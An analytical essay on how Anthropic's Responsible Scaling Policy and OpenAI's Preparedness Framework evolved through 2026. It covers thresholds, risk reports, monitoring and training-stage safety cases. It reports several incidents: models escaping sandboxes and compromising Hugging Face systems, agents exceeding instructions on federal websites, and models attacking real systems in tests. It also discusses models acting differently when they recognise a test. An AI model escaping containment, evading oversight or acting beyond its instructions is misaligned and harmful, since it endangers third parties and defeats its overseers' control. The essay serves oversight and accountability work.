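In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published something close to a change plan for frontier models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could train increasingly capable models as long as they stayed below capability thresholds. If a model reached a threshold before stronger safeguards were ready, the company would pause. But no regulator had to approve the plan or any change to it, and the company has revised it eight times. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

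### The first design

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired a description of a model's capabilities with the safeguards such a model would need. Anthropic had to have security against theft ready before training a model at a given level, and limits on use ready before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

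Claude 2, then a current model, was at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Testers had to count any ability they could draw out with further training that cost less than 1% of the original run. A thief could afford the same training and use it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

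Anthropic scheduled the tests by effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that older training methods would have needed to produce the same model. The company would test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

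Suppose the warning comes at an effective compute of T and the danger begins at 6T. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below T, gets no warning, and tests it again just below 4T. The second test gives the warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (6T ÷ 4T) while staff finish the tests. But if the danger actually began at 3T, the model could reach that level between the two tests. The scheme therefore depended on forecasting dangerous abilities from computing power, which developers still do badly.

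After a warning, the company would check whether the security measures for the next level were ready. If they weren't, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious, staff could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait for the security measures. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

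Anthropic compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody had seen an ASL-4 model and any detailed rules for one would probably be wrong. It promised to define ASL-4, and the tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This was a reasonable compromise between committing early and guessing, since it set the decision rule immediately and postponed part of the evidence plan only until a stated point. Its weakness was that Anthropic's own board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

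### Which promises lasted

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records what happened to these promises. Several of the changes can be placed before or after 22 May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards.

| Promise in 2023 | What Anthropic did | When | How close to the model concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Extended the interval to six months | 15 October 2024 | Seven months before Opus 4 |
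| Warn at a factor of six below the danger | Replaced the figure with informal estimates | 15 October 2024 | Seven months before Opus 4 |
| Require ASL-3 safeguards for a model that can copy itself and survive | Made this ability a reason for more testing and faster preparation | 15 October 2024 | Seven months before Opus 4 |
| Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped the promise | 31 March 2025 | 52 days before Opus 4 |
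| Meet the ASL-3 security standard | Took sophisticated insiders out of the standard | 14 May 2025 | Eight days before Opus 4 |
| Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Made the commitment depend on competitors | 24 February 2026 | 14 days after a statement on Opus 4.6 |
| Have the board approve changes, and publish them | Kept the promise | – | – |

The October 2024 changes followed a review of the first year, in which Anthropic listed its shortfalls. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the factor of six because they had no method for predicting the gap with confidence, so the figure had seemed precise for a year when it could not be measured.

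The same revision dropped prespecified tests. Anthropic would instead make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or give a warning much too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That argument fits the experience with ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic could have updated the tests and still fixed in advance how it would choose them and what score would count as a failure. By dropping the rules for both, it gave itself most of the freedom that the invented cyber company had after seeing its scores.

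In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to have ASL-4 tests ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so numbered levels added needless complexity. The same version of the policy partly met the old promise by adding two higher thresholds, one for help to state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a new one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That would usually happen after a model had already made the upgrade necessary, whereas the original promise had to be met before training went any further.

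### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. The ASL-3 threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had reached this threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore treated the doubtful result as a failed inability argument and relied on safeguards instead.

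This is how an early threshold is supposed to work. If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have released the model under the weaker safeguards while the tests went on. The early threshold also gave staff time to prepare. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Its report on whether the finished safeguards are sufficient covers all four, along with intelligence on likely attackers and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks.

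The timing of the security measures is less reassuring. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to have them in place before training an ASL-3 model, but the company announced the new security standard together with the launch. Eight days earlier, it had also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that gave many users an unguarded model than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

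That argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard, as in May 2025. Staff may have noticed the problem only when they had to certify that they met the standard, or they may have been unable to meet it in time. The public record fits both explanations. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse late changes would have had to ask which was true.

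Anthropic (2025) later made a fuller argument about Opus 4, assessing the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The company finished the report on 26 October 2025, five months after the launch, and published METR's review with it. The policy did not require the report, because Anthropic had judged Opus 4 to be below the relevant threshold for AI research, but the company wrote it as practice for a model that would need one.

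On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What version 3 replaced

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, which is in effect a safety case. Anthropic says it cannot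 commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Its main reason is competition. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a related case for laws that would slow every developer.

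Anthropic had anticipated the competition problem in 2023. Version 1.0 of the policy warned against a race to the bottom and did not allow the company to excuse a dangerous model because other companies' models were dangerous too. The company could relax the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Version 3 instead lets the company argue that its own models add little to the risk that other developers already impose, but if it does, it must say so openly and get explicit approval from its board and the Trust.

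Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely kind of race, in which one rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but the policy no longer requires it to.

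Anthropic also changed what it specifies in advance. It found that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", and now prefers to state what a developer has to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This resembles the goal-setting regulation that worries Leveson. A regulator or board can reject a poor argument, but under version 3 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both employees, normally decide whether it is adequate.

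### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe each threat, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It covers all public models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

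Anthropic issues the reports on a calendar schedule rather than at set stages of a model's development, and separate rules cover models that arrive between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. Under the 30-day rule, staff could use a similar model for a month or more before the public saw any analysis of it, because the 30 days begin only when the company makes its determination.

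The Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to an early commitment. It lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

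These goals suit early commitment because a company has far more control over its own work on safeguards than over what a new model does. This one wasn't trivial, since Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. But Anthropic also judged its own success, and it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". If it had missed the date, it would have had to say so, but it could have continued training.

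### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The 30-day gap was the maximum it had allowed itself in a revision on 8 July. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026) is its most developed safety argument and has eight main claims.

The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. The next three concern the models' goals. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Two more claims concern monitoring and other safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of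 misalignment but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the undiscovered, pervasive kind. The last two claims are that the list of threats is sufficient and that it is unlikely anyone deliberately made a model misaligned.

For the pervasive kind, then, the safeguards are a weak second defence, and the safety case depends mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the present models, and tests of their behaviour. The company says that each alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them.

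Whether that works depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts at even odds and each independent line cuts the odds to a third. Four independent lines reduce the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1%. If the four contain only two independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. Some overlap is likely, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could distort both the record of earlier models and the tests of the present one.

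The report lists serious limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or notice tests more often, than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Misalignment that appears only in some situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Any one of these would weaken several of the eight claims.

Outsiders had a limited role in checking this section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed it for METR using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could block publication but removed nothing. The company also had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the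 model's review took 24 minutes and included a note about its own conflict of interest. It criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed from the public version one of the most informative incidents about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but it did not rewrite the sections.

### A model that only staff can use

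The report also covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but is not slowing development broadly. A safety case tied to release would never have covered Model 2, although the model presents most of the risks METR described in its essay on danger before deployment.

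The report describes how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. This review comes earlier than release, but Anthropic has less evidence when it decides, since Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that a public model gets. To compensate, the policy requires later Risk Reports to include an assessment of whether these decisions still seem reasonable, which can at best improve the next decision.

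### The verdict from February that did not hold

The August report changed a conclusion of the February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the gap. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker from being hired.

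Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It also believes it probably has other such problems it doesn't know about.

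The gap had existed since Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards with Opus 4, so the safeguards that justified that launch were incomplete. Writing the safety argument earlier or later would not have revealed this. Both the policy and the February report relied on the assumption that the filters ran wherever people could use the models, but nobody had measured whether they did. A dynamic safety case would have tracked the share of traffic that the filters screened, and a figure below 100% would have exposed the problem in the first week.

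Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Giving these recent incidents more weight than the written case was prudent, but it means the eight claims did not determine the rating.

### Whether Anthropic moved the goalposts

Critics accuse Anthropic of changing its thresholds as its models approach them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the new definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". Anthropic replies that its early thresholds were badly specified and that it is revising them to match the threats it had in mind.

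The charge is strongest on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report, published 80 days later, concedes that the company's models may give such attackers significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old one. Anthropic can fairly say that "significantly help" was vague, since a good textbook also helps. But the new test is also much more demanding, and Anthropic adopted it when the choice of wording decided whether its models met the threshold.

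In February 2026, the threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which sets a higher threshold because doubling research effort does not usually double progress. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 a year, for instance, doubling the rate means growth by a factor of 81.

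On 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, Anthropic excluded another case. Suppose progress without AI would fall to half its old rate because the easy discoveries are used up, and AI doubles it, restoring the old rate. Anthropic decided that this doubling doesn't count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sound given that purpose, but both clarifications made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic made the second when it already knew that Claude was writing most of its production code.

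The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling and could no longer settle the question. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR (2026) had already found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

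In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a wider investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and the findings together and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

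If a model counts as highly capable, the two promises to delay apply, provided their conditions hold, and an outside review becomes compulsory when the company has removed important information from the public report. Anthropic gave METR extensive access without waiting for a finding that it had crossed the threshold. But METR published its review 83 days after the report, whereas the policy asks compulsory reviewers to comment within 30 days. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Later that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, so the narrower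 wording did not keep the policy from taking effect for long.

The dates support Anthropic's reply best for the October 2024 changes, made when no model was near the thresholds and after staff had tried and failed to apply the rules, and least for the insider exception and the new weapons threshold. Not every revision loosened the policy. One in April 2026 gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, though the Trust had not used that power by the time of the August report.

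Anthropic could answer the charge with little extra work by reporting its results against both the old and new wording in at least one report after each change. It already publishes every version of the policy and lists recent changes in each Risk Report, so readers can compare the rules. But they can't see whether a model that passes under the new rule would have failed under the old one, and they need to know that to judge whether a change corrected a flaw in the rule or let Anthropic avoid it.

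### Google DeepMind's later deadline

Google DeepMind also ties its safety cases to thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached one of these levels. For the levels that concern AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal deployment. Either way, the safety case is due after the company has tested the trained model and before the model is widely used.

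## OpenAI in 2026: from release-stage checks to safety cases for training runs

Anthropic reworded several of its thresholds as its models approached them. OpenAI kept its highest cybersecurity threshold almost word for word from April 2025 until August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. But it had not decided in advance which safeguards it would need while still training such a model, and worked these out over the next few months, during two pauses in training.

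### The rule from April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Each area has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets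 given only a goal.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore had a threshold and a decision rule more than a year before it needed them, but it had not written the standard that safeguards must meet for work to continue. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic had a similar plan for ASL-4 in 2023 and later dropped it.

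The framework ties most testing to release, though it also covers important agents that only staff use. It applies at a checkpoint during development if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This trigger is weak because forecasts of ability have often been too low, and a forecast that is too low gives OpenAI no reason to schedule an early check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, likewise covers released models and only some internal ones.

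Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the limit on overall risk matters most. OpenAI itself judges whether a change stays within that limit. The company did not rely on this clause in its August and September posts about its Critical model.

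### A test that reached real systems

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test got into Hugging Face's systems | Stopped research runs that could reach the internet, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
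| 28 August | New requirements were in place | Restarted its large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September | A research model got out of a restricted training environment | Later linked its second pause to this escape |
| 25 September | OpenAI disclosed incidents involving federal websites | Paused training of its latest models |
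| 28 September | – | Published guidelines for training-stage safety cases |
| 23 October | – | Announced that training had resumed |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI ran tests afterwards, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from them that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

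OpenAI also had monitoring that could have helped, but it had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated the monitoring on internal use of its best models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Its chief scientist said staff had not applied the available monitoring because they had underestimated the model's abilities.

This capability surprise happened during a test, which is a problem for safety cases written after evaluation. A case that starts from the test results comes too late to cover the danger of running the test. Testers want to see the most a model can do, so the framework requires them to use the strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. In a hacking test, they give that version hacking tasks.

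The framework's rules also left a gap around testing. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI had to have safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but a test is neither of these. Although the framework required security controls during development, it did not explicitly require a separate safety argument for a dangerous test.

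After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

### Astra reaches the threshold

In early August, while testing the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), much faster than the 30 days Anthropic allows itself for an internal model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration about the planned delay.

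OpenAI treated its doubt as a reason to add safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. It tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work on the model until that work met the new controls. This was less than the general halt the framework describes for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it was still specifying the controls.

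OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, although *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. The largest planned run stayed on hold while staff trained smaller models to check their behaviour and test the safeguards. Smaller runs are a good source of evidence for an early safety case because they let the developer see how a training method behaves before using it at full scale. But, as when small models are used to forecast ability, a problem may appear only in the large run.

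OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after that announcement. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but it didn't state in either its August or its September post what result would have kept the run on hold. So outsiders can't check whether the evidence met a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The threshold had served its purpose by making the company slow down and spend more on protection. But OpenAI had defined much of the new security standard only after July, when it knew what it would have to protect and what it was losing with each week of delay. On 18 August, it still described the revision of its framework as future work.

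Some of the evidence for release has a similar weakness. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. The improvement is large, and OpenAI had good reason to test for a failure it had just seen. But it had also focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

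Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But five days before that article, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in its Risk Report because its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### The second pause

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, Condon reports, agents found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere. The incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

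The escape of 20 September matters more for the question of timing. It came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run under the new requirements. Containment is one of the easier things to argue for before training, yet the model escaped through a gap, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. An early containment argument therefore needs more than a description of the design. It also needs evidence from repeated attempts to break the containment and to stop a running model.

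OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems came up. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training was running again by 23 October, four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access.

### The guidelines of 28 September

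Three days into the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It calls them initial, says it is working on a framework to codify them, and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gives a detailed account in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026).

The process starts with a structured safety document, which the developer must complete before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The document covers three kinds of protection.

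The first is alignment training, which should make the model less likely to learn bad behaviour. A badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Under the guidelines, AI agents should find and repair such tasks, people should review the data, and staff should track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.

Containment covers both the sandbox and the research systems that host it. The developer should keep attacking its own defences to find flaws. It should also keep unalterable records of what its agents do during training, testing and internal use. Monitoring, the third kind of protection, should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types.

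Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that identifies flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers of the Nimrod safety case had no such report. If a dissenter had asked in writing why H73 was still open, the question would have been hard to ignore. A dissenting report would also make it harder for the training team's managers to claim that nobody had noticed a problem.

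Senior leaders then review the document, including the head or vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework's, in which a safety advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If one veto is enough to stop the run, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If two reviewers had to object, it would be about 35%. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to miss the same things. The dissenting report partly addresses this by giving them a second document to read.

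The company's internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, must also have access to the safety document. Auditors must be able to see enough to check its claims.

Once training is under way, a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it within a set time. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. Boeing had no such rule when it expanded MCAS. OpenAI's rule still depends on someone deciding that a finding could invalidate the case. If OpenAI listed the case's assumptions in advance, a finding that contradicted one of them, such as a gap in network isolation, would trigger the plan without debate.

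Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successors. ITHome's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the training process should make every such use easy to trace so that staff can undo the effects. It also reports that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously, but could make them reluctant to report problems that reflect badly on it.

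After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings. The public would learn most about the runs that went wrong. For other runs, the safety document and the dissenting report would go to overseers and auditors, and the public would have little way of knowing whether an objection had ever changed a plan.

The guidelines give more detail about who can stop a run than about how strong the evidence for going ahead must be. This is understandable, since nobody knows how to specify how much evidence of alignment is enough. But it lets reviewers adjust their standard to each run, which an evidence plan is meant to prevent. Before each run, the training team could at least write down which results from the smaller runs would count against going ahead.

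### Why the checkpoint falls after pretraining

A model in pretraining has no tools and takes no actions, so it can't escape a sandbox or attack a website. During reinforcement learning, it may have tools and access to sensitive systems and networks, and OpenAI said this combination makes such runs especially risky. By this point the developer can also measure the base model's loss, which OpenAI now publishes.

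A safety case at this checkpoint comes before staff or customers rely on the model, while the developer can still change the training tasks, the isolation of the environments and the monitoring. It also covers models that the developer does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The same checkpoint comes late for pretraining. By then the developer has chosen the data, size and architecture and paid for the computing power. The weights also exist, so a thief could copy them and do the reinforcement learning without any of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI also uses pretraining to make its models better aligned, and a document that starts at reinforcement learning can describe this work but comes too late to improve it.

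Architecture is a particular problem because the safety case relies on monitoring. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's internal activity, its actions and any written reasoning available. Feakins and colleagues warned about architectures that perform better but make that reasoning harder to follow. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety employees, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor, and they urge companies not to make this worse. If a company chooses an architecture whose reasoning can't be read before pretraining begins, the reviewers will learn of it only when the model is ready for reinforcement learning. They could still veto the run, but the company would then have to discard an expensive model.

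A short preliminary case before pretraining would cover these decisions without a detailed prediction of the finished model. It could set out the security for the weights, the limits on architecture and the evidence the developer will need before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's proposed document would then be the interim version of a phased safety case.

The safety case will also go out of date as the run continues, because the model's abilities are still changing. The guidelines apply to continuing a run as well as starting one, so a developer could require a new version after each set amount of training. Anthropic scheduled its tests this way in 2023. Without such a schedule, a safety case written for the model at the start of the run could be applied to a much stronger one.

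### What monitoring costs, and how fast it works

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring inference takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. Inference, which is running the model to produce its answers and actions, is only part of a training run. If it takes 70% of a run's computing power and updating the weights takes the rest, monitoring all of the inference would add 14% to the computing power the run needs (0.2 × 70%). The actual figure varies widely between runs.

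A company will be tempted to save that money on work it considers safe, which is roughly how the test in July went unmonitored. OpenAI's new rule simplifies the decision by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff only have to compare a new model with one they already know, rather than forecast its dangerous abilities. A larger successor trained in a similar way will usually be at least as capable.

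The delays were probably a bigger burden than the monitoring. OpenAI said that moving its research to the new security standard had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold on 18 August. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared industry thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)).

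In August, a model could carry on for an hour after OpenAI's monitoring first picked up something worrying. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the most serious kind of alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The September guidelines propose automatic suspension, which would help if nobody responded, but the run could still continue if an employee acknowledged the alert and then hesitated.

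By November, OpenAI had made part of this response faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are good claims for an early safety case because an auditor can test them before the run starts. However, the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the auditor would also need to measure how long it takes to notice a problem.

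### Whether OpenAI can review itself

The dissenting report and the vetoes work only if employees are willing to use them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies the week after the company fired them. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They say the firings, and the way the company handled them, have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

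They maintain that they acted within the company's norms, though this is one side of a dispute. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, the effect on other employees matters for the guidelines. A person asked to write a dissenting report against a run that has cost a lot of money needs to be confident that a harsh report won't harm them. The head of safety, who can veto the run, is also an employee and needs the same confidence.

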